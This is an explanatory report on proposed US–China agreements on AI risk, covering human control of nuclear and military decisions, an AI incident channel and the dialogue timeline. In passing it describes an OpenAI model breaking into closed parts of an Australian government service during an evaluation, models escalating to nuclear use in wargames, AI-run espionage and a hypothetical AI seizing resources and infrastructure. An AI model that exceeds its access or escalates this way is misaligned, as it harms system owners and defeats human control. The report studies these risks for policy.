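# Proposed near-term US–China agreements on AI risk and how feasible they are

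## What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far, and what counts as an agreement

Near-term US–China agreements on AI risk are measures the two governments could take within months, without a treaty, to make accidents and misuse of advanced AI less likely or easier to contain. Analysts have proposed a promise to keep humans in charge of military decisions, a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents, exchanges on how to test new models, and joint statements on AI systems that escape human control and on AI in biological weapons programmes. In the autumn of 2026, President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping adopted some of these measures, mostly in a sentence or two and with little published detail. The proposals do not cover the bigger disputes over exports of advanced chips and which country will lead in AI.

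### Why two rivals see a common danger

The worry centres on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help people defend a phone network or break into it, and both countries have networks full of such flaws. In *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, written after the two presidents met in May 2026, Lauryn Williams and Kuhu Badgi of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, write that each government wants the best commercial models to win the competition but sees a risk that those models will create security threats it cannot manage. Neither has a comprehensive way of handling this at home, let alone with the other.

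In spring 2026, the American company Anthropic gave a limited group of users access to Mythos, a model with strong cyber abilities, which did much to make the danger concrete in Beijing. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute writes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that the Chinese government first saw Mythos as American hype or a pretext to shut China out. Later it began to worry that US firms would build such tools, withhold them, and leave Chinese telecoms and logistics exposed. In the same forum, Paul Triolo writes that Mythos heightened fears in both capitals, including fears about biosecurity and about loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct, stop or contain an AI system.

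In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that China-affiliated actors had used AI to run a largely autonomous espionage campaign against 30 organisations, and that several break-ins had succeeded. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the US side in the talks with China, says "dangerous" Chinese models are being used in cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

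Much of this is fear of each other, which is as likely to produce a race as a joint statement. The two governments could work together on a narrower set of risks: an accident or a stolen model in one country that does harm in the other, and a crisis in which one side mistakes the other's malfunction for an attack. Bessent described the talks in roughly those terms in a 10 November speech covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The rivalry still limits how far either government will go. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Lee expects Beijing to write rules for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, while pushing to deploy them faster.

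### The official steps, 2024 to 2026

Trump and Xi have met unusually often. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* described their May meeting as probably the first of four in 2026. Each meeting so far has served as a deadline for announcing something.

- 14 May 2024, Geneva. Officials of the Biden administration and the Chinese government held the first official talks devoted to AI. Each side gave its own account afterwards, and no second round followed before President Joe Biden left office.
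- 16 November 2024, Lima. Biden and Xi stated that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- 13–15 May 2026, Beijing. China announced a government dialogue on AI as a result of Trump's visit, with no date. The United States had issued no similar statement when CSIS published its analysis the following week.
- 20–23 September 2026, New York and Washington. The first AI talks of Trump's second term took place inside a round of trade negotiations, whose dates come from China's Ministry of Commerce's *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果* (2026), an official briefing on the results.
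- 24–25 September 2026, Washington. The two governments announced a standing AI dialogue and agreed to set up a direct channel for AI incidents.
- 19 November 2026, Shenzhen. Trump and Xi agreed, by Bessent's account, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Trump's own version, in Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), was shorter: the two had agreed that guardrails for AI were good.
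- Mid-December 2026, Miami. The two presidents plan to meet again at the summit of the G20, the group of large economies.

The "SI Dialogue" and the "AI dialogue" are the same talks. Trump wants American documents to call the technology "super intelligence", or SI, while Chinese officials still call it AI.

At trade talks in September, delegations led by Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng discussed AI along with tariff cuts and new councils for trade and investment. A spokesperson for the Chinese Commerce Ministry then told reporters that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was also the first AI dialogue under the Trump administration, though the two countries had held earlier AI talks in Geneva. The arrangement made economic officials responsible for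 AI, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry has treated the subject as another department's responsibility. On 8 October, a Bloomberg reporter asked when the new dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. The ministry's spokesperson, Mao Ning, suggested asking the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's Chinese-language report *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*.

That question still has no public answer. The White House said in its September fact sheet that the next exchange "will occur by November 2026" (quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026), and the Chinese side also gave November as the date. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post from a commentary account of the Chinese state broadcaster, cited a person involved in the Chinese negotiations who said that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned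 to take up concrete problems in November.

No public report up to early December shows that a separate session took place. On 24 November, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary on what the dialogue should take up next, still described the session as set for November. By contrast, the Commerce Ministry announced the new trade council's 13 November video meeting a day after it took place, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of trade council* (2026). AI officials may have met without announcing it, or the session may have been delayed. Or both governments may count the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange. Yonhap had guessed in September that they would, and Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that it would advance the dialogue. If so, they kept the promise only formally, because a leaders' meeting that also had to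 cover trade, Taiwan and Iran would have left little time for the concrete problems that the Chinese negotiator had in mind.

### Four things that "agreed" can mean

A treaty creates obligations in international law. In the United States it normally needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate, and it can set numerical limits and provide for inspections to check them. New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, provided for both, although on-site inspections stopped in March 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026, and Trump wants a successor that includes China. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) explains that Beijing has little reason to accept limits when it has somewhat more than 600 warheads and each of the other two is believed to have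 more than 5,000. A country that trails in AI has a similar motive to avoid caps on AI. None of the near-term proposals requires a treaty.

A political commitment is a public promise between governments that is not legally binding. One example is the declaration that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin released in Shenzhen, which reaffirmed that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, with no time frame. Putin told reporters afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply. The only penalty for breaking such a promise is embarrassment, but the promise can still matter because other governments can quote it back and officials who want to act on it can cite it.

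Parallel declarations are looser still. Each government publishes its own statement, with the same or similar content but no shared text. The results of the September summit came out this way, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety…* (2026). Parallel texts let both sides avoid a dispute over wording, but the texts may not mean the same thing. Zongyuan Zoe Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two official accounts of the May summit and found that both governments claimed stability but meant different things by it. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI is less well documented than either form, since it rests on Bessent's spoken account and a more general line in the Chinese report of the meeting.

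The fourth kind, a working arrangement between agencies, is the least visible. Two ministries or military commands agree on who contacts whom, how often they meet and what they share, in a memorandum of understanding or an exchange of emails. The presidents may endorse the arrangement, but they aren't involved in running it. In September, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry, the two sides agreed to sign such a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. One kind of agreement can also build on another, as when leaders make a public promise and leave their agencies to turn it into routine practice.

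Diplomats call meetings between governments Track 1, and both Geneva and the September round were Track 1 talks. In Track 1.5, officials meet with private experts, usually on the understanding that nobody speaks for a government. Track 2 involves only private experts. The Brookings Institution in Washington and a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a Track 2 dialogue on AI since 2019. Track 2 participants can try out wording that would seem like an offer if it came from an official, but they cannot commit anyone to anything. Yuyuan Tantian interviewed some of the leading participants in these unofficial talks, along with a former OpenAI engineer and a California state senator, and got the impression that the chances of cooperation had improved over the previous few months.

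### Five questions to ask of any proposal

Since the word "agreement" covers so much, it helps to put the same questions to every measure:

1. What exactly does each side promise?
2. Who would do it?
3. What does each side give up or reveal?
4. How would anyone notice a breach?
5. What would change in practice?

In the same September fact sheet, for example, the White House announced that China plans to import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and again in 2028. Chinese importers would carry out the plan and give up some freedom to buy elsewhere. The promise is not legally binding, and China may buy less, but anyone with access to customs statistics could spot a shortfall.

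The AI dialogue commits the two governments only to talk. Its stated purpose is "to exchange views on risks and benefits". Neither government has publicly named its participants, and neither has to reveal anything it would prefer to keep to itself. The one clear breach would be a failure to meet, and the uncertainty over November shows that outsiders cannot reliably detect even that. Any practical change depends on what the officials say to each other. The dialogue may still be useful, because details such as which incidents deserve a warning have to be settled somewhere, but outsiders can learn very little from its announcement about how much risk has gone down.

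### Two meanings of "feasible"

When analysts call a measure feasible, they may mean that two presidents could easily announce it or that two bureaucracies would probably carry it out. A measure often meets only one of these tests, because the details that make a promise more likely to be kept also make it harder to agree on. Vague wording requires nothing of anyone, so nobody objects to it. Liu calls the outcome of the May summit "a mutually useful ambiguity". Once the text has to name an office, define an incident or set a deadline, each agency that would have to act or disclose something has a reason to resist.

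The autumn's announcements fit this pattern. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear what kinds of incident would qualify for the incident channel. Nine days after Shenzhen, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither side had explained how the military pledge would work. The trade council went further over almost the same period. The two presidents chartered it in May and put it into operation in September, and their officials held its first meeting in November. A ministry on each side had a stake in the result, and the council had about $30 billion of goods in each direction to discuss. The AI dialogue has had no comparable gains to negotiate over.

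Governments may also prefer not to publicize useful cooperation, even a technical workshop where two testing bodies compare methods and which costs little more than plane tickets. Closeness to Beijing is a political liability in Washington. Charles Schumer, who leads the Democrats in the Senate, called the three-way summit in Shenzhen "a historic embarrassment". An American official who expects that reaction has reason to keep a useful exchange quiet or to skip it.

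## Human control over nuclear weapons and other military decisions

The US and China have gone further in their statements on military decisions than on any other AI risk. In Lima in 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and analysts now treat that principle as the base for wider commitments. According to Bessent, Trump and Xi reached a much broader agreement in Shenzhen in 2026, covering all "major military actions." The evidence for that agreement is a television interview, whereas both governments put the 2024 statement in writing.

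### The 2024 sentence

The US and Chinese governments' separate accounts of the Lima meeting match on nuclear weapons. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) says the two leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to ...". The English text of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) uses the same phrase, but says they "stressed" this need.

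The American readout has a further sentence, in which both leaders call for care over the risks of military AI and for developing it prudently and responsibly. The Chinese readout omits this sentence, but the ministry's spokesperson included it about three and a half hours later in a longer account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). So Beijing endorsed the general point about military AI but left it out of its main text.

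Neither version of the sentence on nuclear weapons mentions AI, although the surrounding sentences do. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made such a statement before (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

Read literally, the sentence covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon. It leaves out the software that tells a leader an attack is under way, the software that ranks possible responses, and the networks that carry the order. It also leaves out conventional weapons, including those that could hit a nuclear command post. The sentence does not define "human control" either. A president who takes thirty seconds to approve whatever a machine recommends would comply. A government that wrote the launch conditions in advance and let a computer check whether they had been met would arguably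 comply too, since people wrote the conditions. The Soviet Union came close to this with Perimeter, a system for passing on launch orders if an attack had destroyed the leadership.

The Biden administration had already gone further on its own in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The Lima sentence includes neither "informing" nor "executing". It is not publicly known whether American negotiators asked for the wider wording.

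It is also unclear how far Biden's promise carries over to Trump. The leaders at the three-power summit in Shenzhen had an obvious chance to repeat it but didn't. Their declaration, printed in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI. It promises a dialogue on nuclear risks that could still cover AI, though Croucher notes in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026) that the dialogue has no venue or agenda yet.

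### From the sensor to the order

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system of sensors, computers, radio links and people that would detect a possible attack and carry out any response. AI could be used at every step.

1. Sensors: satellites pick up the heat of rocket engines, and radars follow objects in flight. AI could find faint launches against a noisy background. It could also mistake something it has never met for a missile.
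2. Early warning: computers combine the signals, and officers judge whether to report an attack. AI could merge many sources quickly, but the officers might no longer see which sensor had contributed what.
3. Threat assessment: analysts work out who fired, at what, and whether the warheads are nuclear. A model could infer an enemy's intentions from troop movements and intercepted messages, though no past nuclear exchange between two powers exists for it to learn from.
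4. Advice: aides present the leader with options. A language model could draft the summary, and a leader would have no way of noticing an option that the model had left out.
5. Decision: in the United States the president alone can order nuclear use. In China the authority lies with the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. This is the only step that the 2024 sentence clearly covers.
6. Order and transmission: officers authenticate the order and send it to the crews. AI could route messages around damaged links or watch the network for intruders. A fault or a successful intruder could block a real order, or conceivably forge one.

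A missile launched from another continent arrives in about half an hour, and much of that time passes before a leader hears of it. The best argument for using AI in the early steps is that if software confirms or rejects a warning two minutes sooner, the leader has two more minutes to think. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun 2026), a scholar at Tsinghua University calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) unrealistic and wants both sides to consider its benefits as well. However, in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) worries that as both militaries use more AI and their decision loops shorten, a system becomes more likely to set off a conflict by accident. Which effect is larger depends on whether the militaries give the time they save to the leader or write war plans that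 assume a faster response.

Past false alarms show why the steps before a launch decision deserve as much attention as the decision itself. In November 1979, American warning screens showed a large Soviet attack because data from a training scenario had got into the live system. Officers checked the raw sensor data, which showed no attack. In September 1983, Soviet satellites mistook sunlight on clouds for five missile launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction, partly because he thought a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles. In both cases, people caught the computers' error with information that the computers had not used.

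### Why most alarms would be false

To illustrate the size of the problem with invented figures, suppose a real attack has a one-in-a-million chance on any given day. Suppose also that a warning system detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years.

Over a million days, one real attack would be expected, and the system would almost certainly detect it. The same system would also produce about 100 false alarms. Only about one alarm in a hundred would therefore be real. Bayes' rule, which works out how likely a cause is once its effect has appeared, gives the same answer:

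P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.000001) / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.0098

The weakness is that the event is so rare that an alarm on almost any day would be false. The result depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| None | about 1% |
| AI cuts false alarms to a tenth | about 9% |
| A second, fully independent system with the same error rates must also raise the alarm | about 99% |
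| The same, but one false alarm in ten has a cause that fools both systems | about 9% |
| A crisis raises the chance of an attack to one in 1,000 per day | about 91% |
| The same crisis also makes false alarms ten times as common | about 50% |

Adding a second independent warning system helps far more than improving the first, which is why the United States checks satellite warnings against radar. The 2024 sentence does not address the danger of using one AI model to read both the satellite and the radar data. An error in that model can affect both readings, and much of the protection is then lost even though operators still see two confirmations.

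The crisis figures are the least certain because nobody knows how likely an attack is on a tense day, and tension also brings exercises, missile tests and jamming, which can all look like an attack. If a leader treats the alarm as 91% reliable when the right figure is 50%, no detector can correct that mistake.

### When a person adds little

In the original example, adding an officer who recognises nine out of ten false alarms and never dismisses a real one raises the share of reported alarms that are real from 1% to about 9%. If the officer instead passes on every alarm the system shows, the share stays at 1%, even though a human is in the loop.

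Psychologists call this second pattern automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Warning centres have the conditions for it because the system has worked without trouble for years, nobody on duty has ever seen a real attack, and there are only minutes to decide. An officer who wrongly overrules the machine may deprive the country of its chance to respond.

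Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) tested how people's knowledge of AI affects their reliance on its advice. The study gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew very little about AI were somewhat inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little more relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people with a stronger background. Reliance also depended on how competent the researchers made the AI sound. The participants were members of the public and no lives were at stake, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a missile-warning crew. But the pattern suggests a short introductory course on AI could make an officer worse at judging its advice.

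Advice from language models is a separate problem because the models may handle escalation differently from people. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared 214 national security experts with language models playing those experts in the same fictional US–China crisis. Their broad choices were often similar, but the models differed from the people in how readily they chose particular aggressive actions. Telling the models to play a pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models play leaders of nuclear-armed states against each other in 21 games. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games.

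These results come from games in which no real lives were at stake, so they are weak evidence of how often a military system would recommend a nuclear strike. They do show that a leader cannot assume a model's ranking of options reflects the caution of a human staff. This matters at step four of the chain, where a recommendation can shape the decision even if no one has formally delegated it to the model.

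### Four ways to extend the principle

Most proposals respond to the weaknesses above. Sun would extend the principle to the other nuclear powers and to more kinds of weapon, and would deepen it through detailed work on the risks. Sun thinks Trump's wish to be seen as a peace president could allow both changes.

**Early warning and decision support.** Sun proposes breaking nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into steps, from deployment to decision, so that the two sides can identify the risk at each step and look for red lines that both accept. They might then promise that no AI output alone will ever count as confirmation of an attack, or that officers will always check the original data from two independent sensors. A country could announce such a rule while revealing almost nothing about its sensors, but proving that it follows the rule would reveal a great deal, and Sun doubts that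 mutual transparency about nuclear forces is possible soon. Such a promise would be more timely now because the Pentagon believes that China is moving towards a posture in which it could launch a counterstrike on warning of an attack, before the first warhead lands. A false alarm in Beijing was much less dangerous when China planned to absorb a strike first.

**Protection against cyberattack.** Each side would promise not to break into the other's nuclear command networks, with or without AI tools. American and Chinese experts convened by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies examined the danger of such intrusions in *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (2021). Their central concern was that a defender who finds an intruder in the network cannot easily tell spying from preparation for an attack. AI that finds software flaws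 quickly makes such intrusions easier and more frequent. It might also let one side's AI agent enter a nuclear network that the agent's operators never meant to touch.

A pledge to leave nuclear command alone would be a bigger concession than it seems. The same satellites and cables often carry both nuclear and conventional orders, so the pledge would put some valuable wartime targets off limits. Intelligence agencies would also lose access that they may consider essential. A breach would be hard to prove. According to the White House, Biden complained at the Lima meeting about Chinese cyberattacks on civilian infrastructure. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says Xi replied that no evidence supported such claims. Because Beijing denies carrying out cyberattacks, it could easily make the pledge, but for the same reason the pledge would do little to reassure Washington.

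**Shared definitions of human control.** The US and China define human control differently. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, last revised in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a commander may exercise when deploying a weapon, well before it picks a target. China told a UN meeting in 2022 that autonomous weapons are unacceptable if they combine several features, including no human control at any point in their operation and no way to stop them once they have started. A weapon with a working off switch does not fit that description. Each country could therefore sincerely say that its own weapons are under human control while the other disagrees.

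A workable definition of control over nuclear decisions would have to specify what the responsible person sees, how much time they have, what training they need, and what happens if they do nothing. If silence counts as approval, the machine in effect makes the decision. Writing this definition requires no secret information, so it is the easiest extension available. Sun suggests that discussions of definition and scope begin in Track 2.

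**Conventional weapons.** Sun's wording is "other strategic systems with high deterrence potential", which still needs a definition. It could include long-range conventional missiles, anti-satellite weapons, or perhaps large swarms of drones. This extension would be the hardest for both militaries to accept. A drone that needs a person's approval for every strike cannot strike when the enemy jams its radio link, and each side expects the other to jam. Both therefore have a strong incentive to let drones continue alone, especially in the first hours of a war, when a mistake would be most dangerous. Sun advises the two sides to build on agreed principles first and not rush into substantive military talks.

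A narrower rule for peacetime might be easier to agree on. It could set how closely uncrewed vessels may approach the other side's ships and whether a person must be supervising them. Each navy could observe the other's compliance from its own ships. The rule would not need a new forum, because it would fit into the two militaries' existing review of their code of conduct for ships and aircraft that meet at sea. They met in Shanghai on 18–20 November to assess how well they had followed the code and also settled topics for the 2027 working-group meetings, according to the Chinese Ministry of National Defense's *2026年11月国防部例行记者会文字实录* (2026).

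### What Bessent reported from Shenzhen

In November 2026 the American side said that the leaders had already taken the widest of these steps. Back in Washington, Bessent told the television channel CNBC on 20 November that the understanding was among the major achievements of Trump's Asian trip. But in a single interview Bessent described it in three ways, according to Reuters:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
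- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

The first of these promises covers any military decision, including a drone's choice of a single target, while the second covers only major actions. The third applies only to launching an operation and would let machines fight on alone afterwards. The first also assumes that SI will make military decisions with people involved in some way, which is weaker than keeping those decisions with people.

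"Major" has no stated threshold. If a few drones sank a ship in the Taiwan Strait, the side that sent them might consider the attack minor while the other side considered it major. "Involved" is even vaguer, since it could mean approving each strike, supervising with the power to stop it, or signing a plan the week before. The two governments also use different names for the technology, and if "super intelligence" comes to mean only the most powerful models, the American version would not cover the simpler software that guides most weapons.

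In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), China's state news agency Xinhua reports that Xi urged the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and always keep AI under human control. The article presents this as Xi's own view and doesn't mention military decisions. It does report that the two sides "agreed to map out an action plan" for their relationship. Xinhua was evidently willing to report agreements from the meeting, which makes the absence of one on human control more telling.

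A week later, a reporter asked China's Ministry of National Defense whether, after Shenzhen, it would welcome a visit by the American defence secretary. According to the ministry's transcript, spokesperson Chen Xi talked about regular exchanges between the two militaries and carrying out the presidents' consensus, but did not mention AI. Earlier that month, the ministry had described a 2–3 November meeting of the two militaries' crisis-communication group, also without mentioning AI.

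None of this contradicts Bessent. If AI must always stay under human control, then military AI must too, and Xi may have said so at the meeting, or Bessent may have made a general remark more specific. Neither government appears to have published a text of the understanding, and no Chinese official is known to have confirmed it. By contrast, Xinhua and the White House (*U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026) both put the three-power declaration of the same day on their websites within hours, so the two governments were able to publish agreed wording quickly when they had it.

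Bessent, who gave the news, is Treasury secretary and has no authority over the armed forces, which would have to change their rules. A binding version looks unlikely under Trump, who rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the Shenzhen meeting (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). For now, the Shenzhen understanding is best treated as an American report of a conversation.

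### Does an uncheckable promise help?

Sceptics can easily argue that a leader who promises not to let a computer start a nuclear war gives up nothing, because no sane leader wants to do that. Nobody can check the promise either. Sullivan concedes that counting algorithms, let alone working out everything that an algorithm can do, is very different from counting missiles and warheads. An inspector at a command post could see a person at a desk but not how much that person relied on the screen, and the software could change the day after the visit. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association made a similar complaint about the wider Shenzhen declaration, telling Reuters that "we need much more than rhetoric".

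Sullivan answers the first point by arguing that the promise was hard for China to make. The Lima sentence took more than a year to negotiate. Chinese officials start out sceptical of American proposals for reducing risk, and Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so China visibly broke with Moscow by agreeing to it. A government does not normally spend a year resisting words that it considers empty. But this diplomatic difficulty does not show that the Chinese military changed anything, and Sullivan, who worked to get the statement, has reason to rate it highly.

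The stronger defence of the promise is that it could influence later decisions and talks. A public norm gives officers and officials something to cite when a contractor or an ambitious colleague proposes to automate one more step. It would also make an automatic launch system more embarrassing for either government to announce, and it gives the two sides a reason to hold technical talks, since they will eventually have to ask what "control" means. But when Biden and Xi made their statement, VOV World's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* noted that it was unclear whether further talks or action would follow. Two years later, there is no public sign that American and Chinese officials have discussed AI in early warning or agreed on a single definition.

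The norm has done somewhat better. Trump has discarded much of Biden's foreign policy, but his administration now claims a broader version of this commitment as its own success. This is modest evidence that the idea has bipartisan support and will outlast the people who negotiated it.

Being unable to verify the promise may also matter less than sceptics suppose when it comes to the decision to use nuclear weapons, because both leaders already want to keep that decision for themselves. The pressure to automate comes before the decision, when commanders want faster warnings and quicker options, and after it, when they want weapons that keep fighting if communications fail. A promise about those stages would have to change somebody's behaviour, and the 2024 sentence does not cover them. A written rule that no single AI system may confirm an attack would do more to address the false-alarm problem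 than another summit statement that humans are in charge, even if neither side could inspect the other. Each side would benefit from following the rule alone, because a false alarm endangers the country that believes it as well as the country it blames.

The Miami meeting planned for mid-December offers a much smaller test. If the Shenzhen understanding is real, the two governments should be able to publish the same sentence about it, as they did in 2024.

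## A direct channel for AI accidents and crises

In September 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed on a channel for AI incidents. It would help people who have to approve military decisions decide better by letting them quickly ask the other country what has gone wrong. Analysts had already worked out much of how such a channel could operate, but each government's announcement was one sentence long.

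### How an accident can look like an attack

In June 2026 an OpenAI model got into closed parts of an Australian government service that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was running an internal training and evaluation exercise and reported no evidence that the model had reached patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If the model had broken into a Chinese ministry's network instead, investigators in Beijing would have seen an intrusion by a Pentagon contractor's software. OpenAI's explanation would have been true, but it would not have ruled out espionage, because a spy agency would have given the same one.

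Telling an accident from an attack requires knowing what the agent was instructed to do and who instructed it. The victim can't see this information, which is in the records of whoever runs the agent, often in another country. With an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter, the developer may have no records, because the agent runs on someone else's rented server. Finding a Chinese model inside an American network is therefore weak evidence that China put it there.

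Investigators may also have very little time. In January 2003 a worm called Slammer infected about 90% of the world's vulnerable computers within ten minutes and disabled a safety display at a nuclear plant in Ohio for almost five hours. Nobody has established who released it. Slammer was a few hundred bytes of code that could do only one thing. An AI agent can change its methods when a defender blocks it, which makes it harder to recognise a known group of hackers by its habits.

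According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the United States and China have no shared criteria for when an incident deserves a warning and no common understanding of how to respond, so one of them could misread a technical failure as an attack.

A channel addresses only this misreading. Gilad Abiri notes in Caixin that incident notification begins only after something has gone wrong, and wants the two countries to discuss next what developers must do before releasing a powerful system.

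### What the two governments agreed in September

Economic officials discussed a communication channel for AI concerns in New York on 20 September, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that count as national security threats. The leaders' announcement a few days later was vaguer. The White House described it as "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) called it "a communication channel for AI-related incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) likened the channel to the nuclear hotline, a comparison found in neither official sentence.

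In his speech of 10 November, Bessent described a direct channel for the two governments to alert each other to serious incidents, The Straits Times reported. According to EconoTimes, either government could use it to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. Taken literally, that would exclude an incident involving a Chinese open-weight model used by a criminal in a third country, since no Chinese company or agency is running it. It would also exclude a Chinese warning about an American agent that Chinese engineers notice first.

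Most of the working details are missing from the public record:

- **Threshold.** Neither government has said what counts as an incident. After Shenzhen, Trump said that the two leaders had talked about superintelligence with great interest but had not gone into a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).
- **Staffing.** Neither has named an office. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no single American institution clearly owns this kind of diplomacy and that China has a parallel problem.
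- **Form.** The channel could be a telephone, a secure text link or a list of e-mail addresses.
- **Follow-up.** Nothing public says whether the receiver must acknowledge an alert, answer questions or hold back from retaliating while it checks.

Nor does either government appear to have announced that the channel is open.

A direct channel is easier to agree on politically than to work out in detail. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue with China "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. A line that carries warnings and limits nobody's models is far from global governance. Even R Street's *AI Dialogue with China*, whose subtitle advises Washington to talk but not sign anything, lists crisis management channels among the goals that would not constrain American AI development.

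### The hotline and the standing dialogue

In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Ruhl (2024) starts from two Cold War agreements. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 because the Cuban missile crisis had shown that ordinary diplomatic messages were too slow. The Soviet ambassador had been giving telegrams to a messenger and hoping he would not stop on the way. In 1971 the two governments also agreed to tell each other about accidents with nuclear weapons and to give notice of certain missile launches.

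Ruhl would copy both steps. The first is a line for civilian and military AI incidents, either a new one or an existing one that both governments explicitly agree to use for AI. In one of Ruhl's scenarios, an American drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the Pentagon wants to tell the People's Liberation Army (PLA) that whatever the drone is doing is unintended. In another, China learns that an advanced AI system built in a third country is collecting resources on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. The two governments might then have only minutes to act together.

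The second step is an "AI Incidents Measures Agreement", in which each side could also promise to announce large training runs and new military AI systems. The promise about training runs is less feasible now than when Ruhl wrote, because Washington no longer receives the notices it would need to pass on. An executive order by Biden required American companies to tell the US government about such runs, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. Asia Society describes the evaluation process in Trump's own June 2026 order as voluntary, contested and incomplete.

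The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, has published a more elaborate design. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body, AIRID for short, with four functions:

1. It would develop shared definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents.
2. It would exchange routine information on risks, incidents and each country's own rules.
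3. It would set the procedure for notifying the other side of an incident.
4. It would bring the two sides together after an incident to consult and review what happened.

A coordinating group led by appointed representatives would run the channel, much as senior officials led the US–China Strategic and Economic Dialogue under Obama. Subgroups would do the detailed work on both military and non-military matters, bringing in technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists. Existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world, such as Ruhl's stray drone. Godek and Elmgren want to introduce the channel in phases. Their list of functions can be read as a timetable, since officials must agree on what counts as an incident before they can notify each other of one.

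AIRID is modeled on the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), under which American and Chinese officers meet regularly to discuss safety at sea and in the air. Godek and Elmgren conclude from it that such talks can last if the meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides benefit from attending.

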